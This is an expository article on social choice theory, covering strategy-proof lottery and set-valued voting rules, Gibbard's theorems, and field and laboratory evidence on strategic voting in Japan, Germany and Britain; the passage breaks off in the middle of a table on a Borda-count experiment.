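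3. Let voter 2 have *y* first and a third alternative *z* second, and let her swap them. The combined probability of *y* and *z* cannot change, because a voter who liked them almost equally would then have a reason to lie. So *x* keeps *p*. Repeating such swaps for both voters leads to every pair of different first choices, and voter 1's favourite always gets *p*. If the two agree, efficiency gives their favourite probability 1.

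With only two alternatives there is no *z* for the last step, and other strategy-proof rules are possible, as they are without lotteries.

Random dictatorship has serious drawbacks. If 99 of 100 voters rank *c* last and one ranks it first, *c* wins with a probability of 1%. If all 100 have different favourites but the same second choice, that second choice cannot win. As Lederer (2025) notes in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, other rules share the first drawback. By a 2002 theorem of the economist Jean-Pierre Benoît, every strategy-proof lottery rule sometimes gives a chance of winning to an alternative that all voters but one rank last.

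### Honest lotteries that are not efficient

Gibbard also described all the strategy-proof lottery rules, efficient or not. Each is a mixture of unilateral rules, which consult a single voter, and duple rules, which can elect only two alternatives (*Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs*, 2015). *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (2017) gives two examples besides random dictatorship. The randomised Borda rule picks a random voter and elects each alternative with probability proportional to its Borda points on her ballot. The randomised Copeland rule picks two random alternatives and holds a majority vote between them.

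For the 19 voters whose ballots gave three different winners under plurality, Borda and instant runoff, the lotteries are:

| Lottery rule | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 36.8% | 26.3% | 15.8% | 21.1% |
| Randomised Borda | 21.1% | 32.5% | 26.3% | 20.2% |
| Randomised Copeland | 16.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 16.7% |

The two new rules favour broadly acceptable alternatives, but not by much. Under randomised Copeland, a Condorcet winner (an alternative that beats every other head to head) wins only if it is one of the two alternatives the rule draws, which happens with probability 2/*m*. With ten alternatives that is 20%, even if every voter ranks it first, compared with 10% if the winner were picked at random. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) shows that, with three or more voters, no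 strategy-proof lottery rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability higher than 2/*m*.

The same work proves that a strategy-proof lottery rule can be nearly efficient only if it is nearly a random dictatorship. If such a rule chooses among *m* alternatives and never gives a probability above (1 − *ε*)/*m* to an alternative when all voters prefer the same other one to it, the rule must behave as a random dictatorship with a probability of at least *ε*. With five alternatives, for instance, a rule that keeps these probabilities to 2% or less must use random dictatorship at least 90% of the time.

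Another way to judge these rules is by the voters' total utility. *Truthful approximations to range voting* (2013) studies a strategy-proof rule for *m* alternatives. Three-quarters of the time, the rule picks an alternative at random. Otherwise it draws a voter and picks at random from her top √*m* (rounded down) alternatives. If each voter's utilities run from 0 for her last choice to 1 for her first, the rule's expected total is at least 0.37/*m*^(3/4) of the highest possible. With 16 alternatives, the guarantee is less than 5%. Other strategy-proof rules based on rankings cannot do much better in the worst case, because with enough voters none can guarantee more than a constant times 1/*m*^(2/3). With three alternatives, the best guarantee lies between 61.6% and 64.1%.

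A weaker definition of strategy-proofness allows lotteries that are much closer to ordinary voting. It forbids a lie only if the lie would help the voter under all utilities consistent with her ranking. Suppose a rule draws the winner with probabilities proportional to the fifth power of each alternative's first-place votes. If *a* has 50 votes, *b* has 30 and *c* has 20, then *a* has a 92% chance of winning, *b* 7% and *c* 1%. A supporter of *c* who names *b* lowers *c*'s chance, so the lie hurts her if she cares only about *c*. The rule is therefore strategy-proof in the weak sense, although another supporter of *c*, who likes *b* almost as much, would gain from the same lie. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) shows that raising the power brings such rules as close as we like to plurality, and that the same method works for Copeland's rule, which elects the alternative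 with the most head-to-head wins. Lottery rules that are strategy-proof in the strict sense, however, approximate common voting rules poorly, according to a 2010 result by the computer scientist Ariel Procaccia that the paper cites.

### Honesty for some utilities but not others

Lederer's 2025 paper uses a definition between these two. It fixes a set of utility functions and requires only that voters whose utilities belong to that set have no reason to lie.

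One of its rules elects any alternative that at least *n* − *k* voters name, and otherwise uses random dictatorship with equal chances. Suppose there are nine voters and *k* = 1. Seven name *b*, one names *c*, and the last ranks *a-b-c*. If she is honest, *a* and *c* each win with probability 1/9 and *b* wins with probability 7/9. If she names *b* instead, it gets the eight votes it needs to win for certain. The lie replaces a 1/9 chance of *a* and a 1/9 chance of *c* with *b*, so she gains if the gap between *b* and *c* is larger for her than the gap between *a* and *b*. In general, a voter cannot gain by lying if the gap between her first and second choices is at least *k* times the gap between her second and last.

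A second rule elects an alternative that more than half the voters name, and otherwise draws evenly from all the alternatives that anyone names. Suppose there are five alternatives and a voter values her second to fifth choices at 3, 2, 1 and 0. Under this rule, her first choice must be worth at least 9 to guarantee that she cannot gain by voting dishonestly. Under the previous rule, the minimum is 6 if *k* is 1, 9 if *k* is 2 and 12 if *k* is 3. Lederer proves that these requirements are close to the lowest possible for rules that depend only on how many voters put each alternative in each place.

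With at least four alternatives and five or more voters (except six or eight), every lottery rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one sometimes gives a voter a reason to lie, even if all voters attach the same utilities to their first, second and later places. Part of the proof needs only three voters, who rank *x-y-…-z*, *y-z-…-x* and *z-x-…-y*. Each can make her second choice the Condorcet winner by moving it to the top. To remove the incentive to do this, the lottery must give each voter an expected utility no lower than her utility from her second choice. But *x*, *y* and *z* are each one voter's first choice, another's second and the third's last. If a second choice is worth more than the average of a first and a last choice, no lottery can satisfy all three voters. If it is worth less, the proof uses five-voter profiles in which a voter who would get her second-to-last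 choice gains by creating a majority cycle.

With three alternatives there is one exception. If every voter values her second choice halfway between her first and third, a rule can elect the Condorcet winner when there is one and draw evenly from all three alternatives when there is not, without becoming manipulable. The result no longer holds if the utilities change slightly.

Suppose a rule must be efficient and give voters no reason to lie, even those who are almost indifferent between their two favourites. If *ℓ* of *n* voters rank an alternative first, the rule can guarantee it a probability of hardly more than *ℓ*/*n*, which random dictatorship already provides. Rules can rely less on chance only if voters feel strongly about their first choices.

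Some people may prefer whichever lottery is more likely to produce the better result when each is drawn once, rather than the one with the higher expected utility. According to Lederer's 2023 thesis, if there are at least four alternatives and an odd number of voters (five or more), no lottery rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when one exists is strategy-proof for such people.

If every profile that can occur has a Condorcet winner and the number of voters is odd, electing that winner is strategy-proof without any use of chance. The only other strategy-proof lottery rules under which each alternative can win for certain are random dictatorships and mixtures of a random dictatorship with the Condorcet rule.

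### Comparing sets of winners

A rule can also return all the alternatives that tie for first and leave the final choice to a chairperson, a random draw or a second vote. We then need to know how voters compare sets of alternatives before we can say whether a voter gains by lying.

Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences Under Conditional Expected Utility*, give an example in which a voter values *c* at 3, *b* at 2 and *a* at 1. If each member of a set is equally likely to win, then {*b*}, {*a*, *c*} and {*a*, *b*, *c*} are all worth 2 to her. But if she believes that the chances of *a*, *b* and *c* surviving the final stage are in the proportions 5 to 3 to 2, then {*a*, *b*, *c*} is worth 1.7 to her and {*a*, *c*} about 1.57, while {*b*} is still worth 2.

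John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz avoided such details in a theorem they published in 2000. Its best-known form covers optimists, who judge a set of winners by its best member, and pessimists, who judge it by its worst. Suppose there are at least three alternatives and each is the only winner at some profile. If neither an optimist nor a pessimist can ever gain by lying, some voter is a nominator, meaning her first choice is always among the winners.

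A nominator has much less power than a dictator, because other alternatives may win alongside her favourite. The omninomination rule, which returns every alternative that anyone ranks first, makes every voter a nominator, and neither optimists nor pessimists can manipulate it. It also treats all voters equally and all alternatives equally, but it hardly narrows the choice when opinions differ. Duggan and Schwartz's original version of the theorem excludes this rule by requiring a single winner in certain nearly unanimous profiles, which leaves only dictatorships.

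Karmokar and colleagues consider voters who rank sets by expected utility and rules that may choose among sets by lottery. If voters may hold any beliefs about how the winner is then picked from the set, the only strategy-proof rules that respect a unanimous first choice are random dictatorships, so allowing rules to return sets does not make any others possible.

More is possible if voters expect an even draw from the chosen set. A bi-dictatorial rule, which returns the first choices of two fixed voters, is honest for the same reason as a random dictatorship with two equally likely dictators. The same rule with three fixed voters can be manipulated. Suppose one of them values *a* at 10, *b* at 9 and *c* at 0, and the other two name *a* and *c*. If she names *a*, the set is {*a*, *c*}, worth 5 to her on average. But *a* is in the set whatever she names, so she does better to name *b*, which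 gives {*a*, *b*, *c*}, worth 6.33.

Karmokar and colleagues find that the strategy-proof rules in this even-draw model are lotteries over bi-dictatorial rules when there are at least four alternatives, or three alternatives and at most three voters. With three alternatives and at least four voters, some strategy-proof rules are not lotteries over deterministic strategy-proof rules. These rules set the probability that an alternative is in the chosen set according to which voters rank it first.

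### Kelly's weaker requirement

In 1977 the economist Jerry Kelly proposed counting a lie as a manipulation only if the voter likes every member of the new set at least as much as every member of the old one, and likes some member of the new set more than some member of the old one. She then gains, or at least does not lose, however the final stage works.

Plurality fails even this test if it returns all tied alternatives. In the nine-voter election, four voters name *a*, four name *b* and the ninth ranks *c-b-a*. Her honest vote results in {*a*, *b*}, but naming *b* results in {*b*}, which cannot be worse for her and may be better.

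Some rules based on majority votes meet the requirement if rankings have no ties. One is the top cycle, the smallest set whose members all beat every alternative outside it head to head. If three voters rank *a-b-c*, *b-c-a* and *c-a-b*, it returns all three alternatives. The first voter could make *b* the only winner by reporting *b-a-c*, but she might then lose a chance of getting *a*, so this does not count as a manipulation. Lederer reports a theorem that, under mild conditions, the top cycle is the only rule based solely on majority margins that meets a slightly stronger requirement.

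This kind of honesty is limited. If the voters in the example expect an even draw from the three alternatives, and the first voter likes *b* nearly as much as *a*, she has a good reason to lie. The top cycle can also be very large. In the earlier committee, *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *d*, *d* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, so the top cycle includes *d* even though all three members prefer *b* to *d*.

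The cost rises if voters may report ties, for example by leaving several candidates unranked. Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer, in *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions*, then prove three results about rules that are strategy-proof in Kelly's sense:

- With at least four alternatives and three voters, no efficient rule can depend only on how many voters put each alternative in each place.
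- If an efficient rule depends only on how many voters prefer each alternative to each other one, its winners must include at least one of every voter's favourites.
- If each alternative can be the only winner at some profile, the rule sometimes includes an alternative that loses every head-to-head majority vote.

In these results, an efficient rule must also exclude an alternative when some voters prefer another and the rest are indifferent between the two. The second result means that one eccentric voter among a million can keep her favourite in the set. Brandt and colleagues describe the common theme as indecisiveness, meaning that a rule of these kinds that voters cannot manipulate often has to leave the final choice to a later procedure.

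### Choosing both ends of a line

Restricting preferences helps with sets, as it did with single winners. Suppose a region must choose landfill sites along a road, and its residents have single-dipped preferences, each with a worst point on the road. Each resident's favourite site is then one end of the road. If the residents use a strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity to choose a single site, only the two ends can win.

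In *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains*, Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Khare (2026) allow any set of sites to be chosen, as long as each site in it is somebody's favourite. The possible outcomes are then the west end, the east end or both. Everyone prefers her favourite end alone to both ends, and both ends to the other end alone, so it is clear how each person ranks these sets.

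They prove that the strategy-proof rules are a form of voting by committees, with one committee for each end and the requirement that at least one end must be chosen. An anonymous rule needs only two thresholds. With nine residents, for example, it might choose the west end if fewer than four favour the east, both ends if four to six do, and the east end if seven or more do. An extra vote for the east can only move the outcome towards the east, so no resident or group can gain by misreporting which end they favour. If the two thresholds are equal, the rule always chooses a single end.

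The result requires each voter's favourite to be an end of the road, but the rest of her ranking doesn't matter. It also requires chosen sites to be voters' favourites, since otherwise the rule may choose an interior site. Finally, "both ends" must be an acceptable outcome. If the region wants only one landfill, it still needs a way to choose between the ends that gives voters no reason to misreport their preferences.

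### Rules that return a ranking

A hiring committee may need a ranking of all the applicants in case the first declines. We then need to say when a voter prefers one group ranking to another. A common assumption is that she prefers the one that orders fewer pairs of alternatives differently from her own ranking. The number of such pairs is called the Kemeny distance, after the mathematician John Kemeny.

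The Kemeny rule chooses a ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements in total with the voters' rankings, but voters can manipulate it. In one example, five voters rank *a-b-c-d*, *c-d-a-b*, *d-b-a-c*, *b-c-d-a* and *a-d-c-b*, and the rule returns *d-a-b-c*, which differs from the fourth voter's ranking on four pairs. If she reports *c-b-d-a* instead, the rule returns *c-d-a-b*, which differs from her true ranking on three pairs.

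*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* shows that a strategy-proof rule for producing a group ranking cannot be both anonymous and unanimous if there are at least five alternatives and an even number of voters, or four alternatives and a number of voters divisible by four. Unanimous here means that if every voter ranks *x* above *y*, the group ranking does too.

A SAT solver proved the two smallest cases, five alternatives with two voters and four alternatives with four voters. The same method had confirmed the smallest case of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but the first case here has 14,400 profiles. After the program merges profiles that differ only in who cast which ballot and leaves out outcomes that violate unanimity, 227,880 variables and more than 59 million conditions remain, yet the solver needed less than a minute.

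The result extends to more alternatives because we can place the extra ones at the bottom of every ballot in the same order, and to any multiple of the number of voters because we can copy every ballot the same number of times. The human-readable proof is more than 20 pages long and uses about 200 profiles, so the paper also includes a check of the whole theorem in Isabelle.

The numbers of alternatives and voters matter. With four alternatives and three or five voters, the solver found rules that satisfy every requirement. With three alternatives or fewer, the Kemeny rule is strategy-proof for any number of voters, given suitable tie-breaking. For five or more alternatives and an odd number of voters, the question is open unless we strengthen unanimity so that the group must follow all voters but one whenever they agree.

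The result also requires anonymity, because some strategy-proof, unanimous rules are neither anonymous nor dictatorial. In this respect it is weaker than the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which requires only that there be no dictator.

Suppose a rule must return the majority's order whenever the head-to-head votes form a ranking without ties. With four alternatives and at least three voters, no such rule is strategy-proof.

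The same work measures how much a voter can gain from manipulation by counting the pairs of alternatives that the group ranking orders as she does. Under the Borda count and similar scoring rules, she may go from no such pairs to some, so there is no finite limit on the ratio by which she can gain. Under a rule that orders alternatives by their lowest place on any ballot, she can multiply the number of pairs by at most *m* − 2 when there are *m* alternatives, which still allows up to four times as many with six alternatives.

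### Ballots of any kind

Score voting asks each voter to rate every alternative, say from 0 to 10, and elects the one with the highest total. Its ballots show how strongly people feel, which a ranking cannot. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply directly, because it assumes ballots are rankings.

Gibbard's 1973 paper contains a more general theorem that does apply. It covers any kind of ballot, including scores and approvals, as long as the ballots determine a single winner. A voter's ballot is dominant if, whatever the others submit, no other ballot would give her a better result. If at least three alternatives can win and every voter has a dominant ballot for each ranking she might hold, then one voter is a dictator, meaning that for each possible winner she has a ballot that elects it whatever the others do.

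The proof turns such a system into an ordinary voting rule:

1. For each voter and each ranking, select a dominant ballot. A new rule asks for rankings, fills in the selected ballots and counts them by the original method. It is strategy-proof, because the ballot it submits for an honest voter is always her best.

2. Every alternative that could win originally can still win. Suppose some ballots elect *x*. Replace them one at a time with dominant ballots for voters whose favourite is *x*. Each replacement must do at least as well for such a voter as the ballot it replaces, so *x* keeps winning.

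3. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in its stronger form, the new rule has a dictator among the possible winners. Suppose she submits her selected ballot for a ranking with *x* first, but some other ballots from the rest make *y* win. Replace their ballots one at a time with selected ballots for voters who like *y* best. As in step 2, *y* keeps winning, but the new rule must elect *x*. So her ballot elects *x* against every possible set of other ballots.

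An example shows why score voting has no best ballot. Suppose a voter values *a* at 10, *b* at 6 and *c* at 0, and considers giving them those scores.

| Totals from the other voters | With her honest scores | A better ballot |
|---|---|---|
| *a* 50, *b* 55, *c* 20 | *b* wins by 61 to 60 | Give *b* 0, and *a* wins by 60 to 55 |
| *a* 20, *b* 50, *c* 58 | *c* wins by 58 to 56 | Give *b* 10, and *b* wins by 60 to 58 |

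She should give *b* the lowest possible score in the first case and the highest in the second. Being asked for her exact utilities doesn't help her tell which case she is in, and it gives her more room to exaggerate than a ranking would.

Gibbard's theorem for arbitrary ballots has the widest scope of the results about rules that choose a winner without using chance. His 1977 theorem on lotteries, the Duggan–Schwartz theorem and the impossibility for group rankings all assume that voters submit rankings. Some work on lotteries goes beyond rankings, including a 1980 proof by Aanund Hylland, cited in Lederer's thesis, of a version of the random dictatorship theorem for voters who report utilities. The upper limit of a constant times 1/*m*^(2/3) on guaranteed welfare also covers rules that use scores, but only if they choose the winner from the ballot of one randomly drawn voter. *Truthful approximations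 to range voting* reports no strategy-proof rule that uses everyone's scores and does better with many alternatives, but it does not prove that none exists.

### When approval voting is sincere

Under approval voting, each voter approves as many alternatives as she likes, and the alternative with the most approvals wins. A voter who considers every alternative either acceptable or unacceptable, and is indifferent within each group, can safely approve exactly the acceptable ones. Withholding approval from an acceptable alternative or approving an unacceptable one can only make no difference to her or replace an acceptable winner with an unacceptable one.

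This does not contradict Gibbard's theorem, which requires a dominant ballot for voters with full rankings too. A voter who ranks *a-b-c* has to decide whether to approve *b*. She should approve only *a* if the race is between *a* and *b*, but both *a* and *b* if it is between *b* and *c*. Both ballots are sincere in the usual sense that she never approves an alternative while leaving out one she prefers. So approval voting can reward strategy without rewarding her for misstating the order of her preferences.

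If ties are broken in a fixed order, a voter who knows all the other ballots always has a sincere ballot that is as good for her as any other. Let *x* be the best alternative she can elect. If she approves *x* and everything she prefers to it, *x* wins. No worse alternative can win, because some ballot elects *x*, and approving *x* but none of the worse alternatives helps *x* against them as much as any ballot could. No better alternative can win, because *x* is the best she can elect.

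The argument relies on her knowing the other ballots. Suppose she ranks *a-b-c-d* and knows only that the other ballots leave either *a* and *b* or *c* and *d* tied for first, with ties going to *b* and *d* respectively. Her best ballot approves *a* and *c*, which elects the better of the two leaders in each case. This ballot is insincere because it leaves out *b*, which she prefers to *c*. No sincere ballot does as well, because one that includes *c* must also include *b*, which lets *b* win the tie with *a*, and one that leaves out *c* lets *d* win the tie with *c*.

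Approval ballots can also fill several seats, for example when voters approve parties and a rule divides a council's seats among them. Lederer assumes that each voter wants as many seats as possible for the parties she approves. Under this assumption, giving every seat to the party with the most approvals is strategy-proof, but it ignores minorities. In an example with 12 voters and four seats, party *a* has seven approvals and takes all four seats. Party *c* gets none, although three voters, a quarter of the electorate, approve only *c*.

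A rule that instead tries to give as many voters as possible at least one seat can give one seat each to *a*, *c*, *d* and *e*. One of the seven voters who approve *a* also approves *b*. If she approves only *b* on her ballot, the rule can replace *d* or *e* with *b*, and she gets two seats she approves of instead of one. Lederer and colleagues prove that no anonymous rule for this problem can both be strategy-proof and always represent voters in proportion to their numbers.

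## How often do people vote strategically?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that a voter could sometimes gain by lying. It would still be true if every voter were honest, so studies of how people vote cannot test it and can only show how much it matters in practice.

Voting for someone other than one's first choice is a manipulation only if it changes the winner. A voter who abandons a hopeless candidate in a district won by 5,000 votes does not change the result, although she may have been wise to prepare for a closer race. Field studies therefore look for ballots that would have helped the voter if the race had been close.

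### Strategic voters who vote for their favourite

Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, distinguish strategic voters from misaligned votes, which earlier research had often confused. A strategic voter considers which candidates might be nearly tied and casts the vote that would benefit her most if it decided the election. A misaligned vote is a vote for someone other than the voter's favourite. In their model, only strategic voters cast misaligned votes, but most strategic voters have no reason to.

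Suppose a voter values *c* at 10, *b* at 7 and *a* at 0. If the election is nearly tied, her vote can turn a loss into a tie or a tie into a win. With a coin toss to break ties, either change is worth half the difference between the two candidates. If 90% of near-ties are between *a* and *b*, and the other two pairs account for 5% each, the values of her two sensible votes are:

- Vote for *c*: ½ × (0.05 × 3 + 0.05 × 10) = 0.325
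- Vote for *b*: ½ × (0.90 × 7 − 0.05 × 3) = 3.075

She should vote for *b*. But if all three near-ties are equally likely, a vote for *c* is worth 2.17 and a vote for *b* only 0.67, so by the same calculation she should vote honestly, for *c*.

Now suppose that 45 of 100 voters like *a* best, 40 like *b* and 15 like *c*, and that everyone expects a race between *a* and *b*. If all 100 are strategic, only the 15 supporters of *c* have a reason to cast misaligned votes, so counting those votes would give an estimate of 15% strategic voters instead of 100%.

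### How expectations can choose the winner

When many voters act strategically, each one's best vote depends on how she expects the others to vote. In Roger Myerson and Robert Weber's 1993 model, an equilibrium is a set of expectations that prove correct when people vote based on them. Under plurality voting, the same voters can have several equilibria.

For example, suppose 28 voters rank *a-b-c*, 28 rank *b-a-c* and 44 rank *c-a-b*, and all of them are strategic.

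| What voters expect | Votes for *a*, *b*, *c* | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A race between *a* and *c* | 56, 0, 44 | *a* |
| A race between *b* and *c* | 0, 56, 44 | *b* |
| A race between *a* and *b* | 72, 28, 0 | *a* |
| *c* ahead, with *a* and *b* equally likely to catch up | 28, 28, 44 | *c* |

Head to head, *a* beats *b* by 72 to 28 and *c* by 56 to 44, yet *b* wins in one equilibrium and *c* in another. In the last row, the 56 voters who like *c* least split their votes because they have no information about which of *a* and *b* to support. Everyone votes honestly and no single voter could change the result, so the profile is not manipulable in the theorem's sense, even though a majority would gain by coordinating.

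A poll that puts *a* slightly ahead of *b* could end the deadlock. Some supporters of *b* would switch to *a*, expecting it to have the better chance of catching *c*. That would make *b* look even weaker and give its remaining supporters more reason to switch. As Eggers and Vivyan note in *Who votes more strategically?*, the political scientist Maurice Duverger argued in 1954 that plurality tends to produce two main parties partly because strategic voters abandon the less popular ones. Small laboratory elections support this account of polls. Kawai and Watanabe cite experiments from the 1990s by Robert Forsythe, Myerson and others, in which participants were more likely to vote strategically when they had seen polls or shared a history of past votes.

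Real elections do not fit the model exactly. With three candidates, it predicts that the third gets either no votes or exactly as many as the second. In the Japanese districts that Kawai and Watanabe studied, third-placed candidates did get votes, but trailed the runner-up by 28 percentage points on average. Kawai and Watanabe therefore add sincere voters to the model and replace its assumption about expectations with a weaker one, that voters consider near-ties between stronger candidates at least as likely as near-ties between weaker ones.

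### Japan: similar towns in different districts

We can't tell from votes alone whether people voted strategically, because someone who votes for *b* may simply like *b* best. Arianna Degan and Antonio Merlo prove that sincere voting can explain any set of votes from a single election, given suitable preferences (cited in Spenkuch 2013, *On the Extent of Strategic Voting*). Every field study therefore needs some further assumption about what voters want.

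Kawai and Watanabe estimate preferences from the voters' ages, incomes and schooling and from the candidates' parties and experience. They then compare similar towns in different districts. Suppose two liberal towns each face a liberal, a centrist and a conservative candidate, but one town is in a liberal district and the other in a conservative one. Sincere voters should vote alike in both towns. Strategic voters in the conservative district may give up on the liberal and support the centrist, so a systematic difference in how the towns vote suggests strategic voting.

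The data come from 175 districts in Japan's 2005 general election, according to an earlier version of the paper, Kawai and Watanabe (2010). The published version estimates that 63.4% to 84.9% of voters were strategic and puts misaligned voting at only 1.4% to 4.2%. The estimates are ranges because the data do not show which near-ties voters expected, and different expectations imply different shares of strategic voters.

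The two figures are so far apart because few Japanese voters favoured a candidate with no real chance of winning. Of the 175 districts, 158 had only three candidates, and the Communist Party, which stood in nearly all of them, averaged under 8% of the vote. Most strategic voters already supported one of the two leading candidates.

Even a few misaligned votes can change how many seats a party wins. The 2010 version gives a slightly higher estimate of misaligned voting, 2.4% to 5.5%. It also estimates that if everyone had voted sincerely, one party would have won 17 to 40 more of the 175 seats and another would have won 20 to 45 fewer.

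These numbers depend on how well the model predicts sincere votes. If a whole district likes a candidate for reasons the model leaves out, the extra votes can look strategic. The gap between strategic and misaligned voting is more certain than the exact share of strategic voters, because it follows from how few people supported a candidate with no chance.

### Germany: one voter, two ballots

German elections offer a more direct measure of preferences, because each voter casts two votes. The list vote goes to a party and largely determines its share of seats in parliament, so nearly everyone does best by voting for the party she wants to strengthen. The candidate vote elects a local member by plurality, so a supporter of a small party has a reason to vote for another candidate instead of her party's own.

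In 2009, about half of the people who gave their list vote to a small party voted for another party's candidate. Some of them may just have liked that candidate better. To allow for this, Spenkuch compares results for the same candidate across polling precincts in the 2005 and 2009 elections. If everyone votes sincerely, a candidate should do about 10 points better in a precinct where their party's list vote is 10 points higher. Candidates with a real chance of winning come very close to this. Those with no chance gain only about 6.5 points, which implies that roughly 35% of their supporters vote for someone else. Under more than 25 other definitions of who had a chance, the estimates range from 28% to 41%.

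Several patterns suggest that the deserters have strategic reasons:

- Voters are about three times as likely to desert a hopeless candidate if an allied party's candidate can still win.
- Among supporters of the liberal FDP who voted for another party's candidate in 2009, 83% chose the Christian Democrats, their coalition partner.
- Runners-up keep their supporters even when they trail far behind, so people are not simply joining the winning side.

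Spenkuch estimates that about one district in ten would have had a different winner if everyone had voted sincerely, though the changes partly cancel out in the national totals.

The 35% is a share of voters whose favourite has no chance, so it should be compared with Kawai and Watanabe's 63% to 85%, not their 1.4% to 4.2%. The remaining gap may come from the methods as much as from the countries. There may also be no fixed share of people who vote strategically. Germans deserted hopeless candidates more often in 2005, when many saw the election as critical, than in 2009. Spenkuch (2018), in *Expressive vs. strategic voters*, finds that voters do not divide neatly into sincere and strategic types. The main patterns fit neither the theory that people vote to affect the result nor the theory that they vote to express support for their favourite.

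An unusual by-election provides a check that does not require comparing two ballots. *Please Don't Vote for Me* (Spenkuch 2012) studies a German district whose 2005 vote was delayed by a candidate's death. Because of a flaw in the seat formula, a party could gain a seat by receiving fewer votes, so some of its supporters had a reason to vote against it. Spenkuch uses their response to derive a lower bound of 9% on strategic voting.

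### Britain: asking voters what they want and expect

Researchers can ask people directly about their preferences and expectations. *From strategic voters to strategic options* (Fieldhouse and Fisher, 2026) uses survey answers from more than 60,000 voters in the British elections of 2015, 2017, 2019 and 2024. The voters scored each party from 0 to 10 for how much they liked it and from 0 to 100 for its chance of winning locally.

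Suppose a voter rates how much she likes the Greens at 10, Labour at 7 and the Conservatives at 2, but rates their chances of winning at 5, 50 and 40. Fieldhouse and Fisher would call Labour a strategic option for her, because it is not her favourite but has a better chance than her favourite of defeating a party she likes less. They find that 28% of voters had at least one strategic option and that 39% of those voters chose one. These votes made up 10.9% of the total overall, and their share rose from 6.5% in 2015 to 14.7% in 2024.

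Almost half of strategic voters liked the Greens best. Older studies often considered only the three leading parties in each constituency and so missed many such voters. In the same data, leaving out the smaller parties lowers the estimated rate of strategic voting from 10.9% to 5.7%.

Voters were more likely to take a strategic option if they liked it much better than the party they wanted to stop, if it was well ahead of their favourite, and if it was in a close race with the party they wanted to stop. André Blais and Richard Nadeau had found a similar pattern in Canada. All three factors increase the value of voting for the strategic option in the calculation described earlier.

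When asked why they voted as they did, only 36% of those who voted for a strategic option said that they really preferred another party with no chance of winning. Many said they had voted for the best party, even though they had given another party a higher score. Some may have meant the best party that could win. Others may have had no strategic reason, since Fieldhouse and Fisher's definition counts votes that fit a strategy, whatever the voter's motive.

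Strategic voting is hard to distinguish from voting with other motives. Some surveys suggest that voters abandon small parties about as often under proportional representation as under plurality, although proportional representation gives them much less reason to. In *Strategic voting or confounding?*, Eggers, Li and Rubenson (2026) repeat that kind of analysis with an outcome that should involve no strategy, the party people say they identify with. The analysis still appears to show strategic behaviour. People may feel closer to popular parties in ways that the survey scores do not capture. A more careful design reduces the problem but does not remove it.

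Eggers and Vivyan correct for part of this error by measuring how much more often people vote tactically when it would benefit them than when it would not. Mistakes and misreported answers that are equally common in both situations cancel out. By this measure, older and richer British voters are more strategic than younger and poorer ones.

Comparing similar places with different rules also avoids relying on survey scores. Spenkuch cites a 2011 study of Brazilian mayoral elections by the economist Thomas Fujiwara, who compared cities just above and just below the cutoff that determines their voting rule. Voters deserted third-placed candidates more often under plurality than with a runoff. Since cities close to the cutoff should otherwise be alike, this is good evidence that voters respond to the incentives a rule creates.

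### Is there less to gain under instant runoff?

Under instant runoff, a voter who ranks *a-b-c* may do better to put *b* first if only *b* can beat *c* in the final round, as in an earlier example. This weakens supporters' argument that the rule lets people rank their favourite first without wasting their vote.

In the JOP Blog post *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki explain how they measure what such opportunities are worth. They take preferences from 160 election surveys with about 220,000 voters. For each voter, they calculate how much she can expect to gain by casting her best ballot instead of an honest one, under both plurality and instant runoff. They vary how precisely she can predict the result and how many other people vote strategically.

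When voters can predict the result fairly precisely and few others vote strategically, the average benefit of strategic voting is about five times higher under plurality than under instant runoff. The gap widens when predictions are less precise and strategic voting is more common. But when predictions are precise and everyone else votes sincerely, a larger share of voters could gain, on average, under instant runoff, although each gains less.

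Under plurality, each supporter who abandons *c* gives *c*'s other supporters more reason to do the same. Under instant runoff, by contrast, people vote strategically by ranking *b* first to save it from early elimination, and once enough of them have done so, the rest can rank their true favourite first.

*The probability of casting a pivotal vote in an instant runoff voting election* is less favourable to instant runoff. Its simulations suggest that the two rules may offer broadly similar opportunities for strategic voting. But these examples are stylised, so Eggers and Nowacki's comparison, which uses real preferences, is more informative about actual electorates.

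Of all the evidence here, these estimates come closest to the subject of the theorem, because they measure what a voter could gain by voting strategically, not how she actually votes. They therefore cannot show how voters use ranked ballots in places that have recently adopted them, such as Maine and Alaska. Unlike the simulated manipulation rates in an earlier section, they assume that the voter does not know exactly how everyone else will vote.

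### Laboratory elections

Researchers can assign preferences in a laboratory by paying participants different amounts for different winners, so they know which ballots are honest. Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, used this method to study the Borda count with 144 participants, who voted in committees of three at the University of Bonn.

One member of each committee ranked *a-b-c-d* and knew that the others ranked *b-a-c-d* and *c-b-a-d*. The others knew only their own preferences. Each ballot gave 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. If the other two voted honestly, the informed member could produce these totals:

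| Informed member's ballot | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: *a-b-c-d* | 9 | 10 | 8 | 3 | *b* |
| Manipulation: *a-d-c-b* | 9 | 8 | 8 | 5 | *a* |
| Cautious: *b-a-c-d* | 8 | 11 | 8 | 3 | *b* |

She earned €4.20 if *a* won, €2.70 for *b*, €0.90 for *c* and nothing for *d*. The manipulation therefore gained her €1.50 if it worked, but it gave *a* a lead of only one point. If the member who liked *b* best swapped *a* and *c* on his ballot, *c* would win.

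In half of the sessions, the informed member also saw the other two ballots before voting. Kube and Puppe ran each version with two sets of payments for the other members, but kept the informed member's own payments the same.

| What the informed member knew | How often she manipulated | Her average earnings |
|---|---|---|
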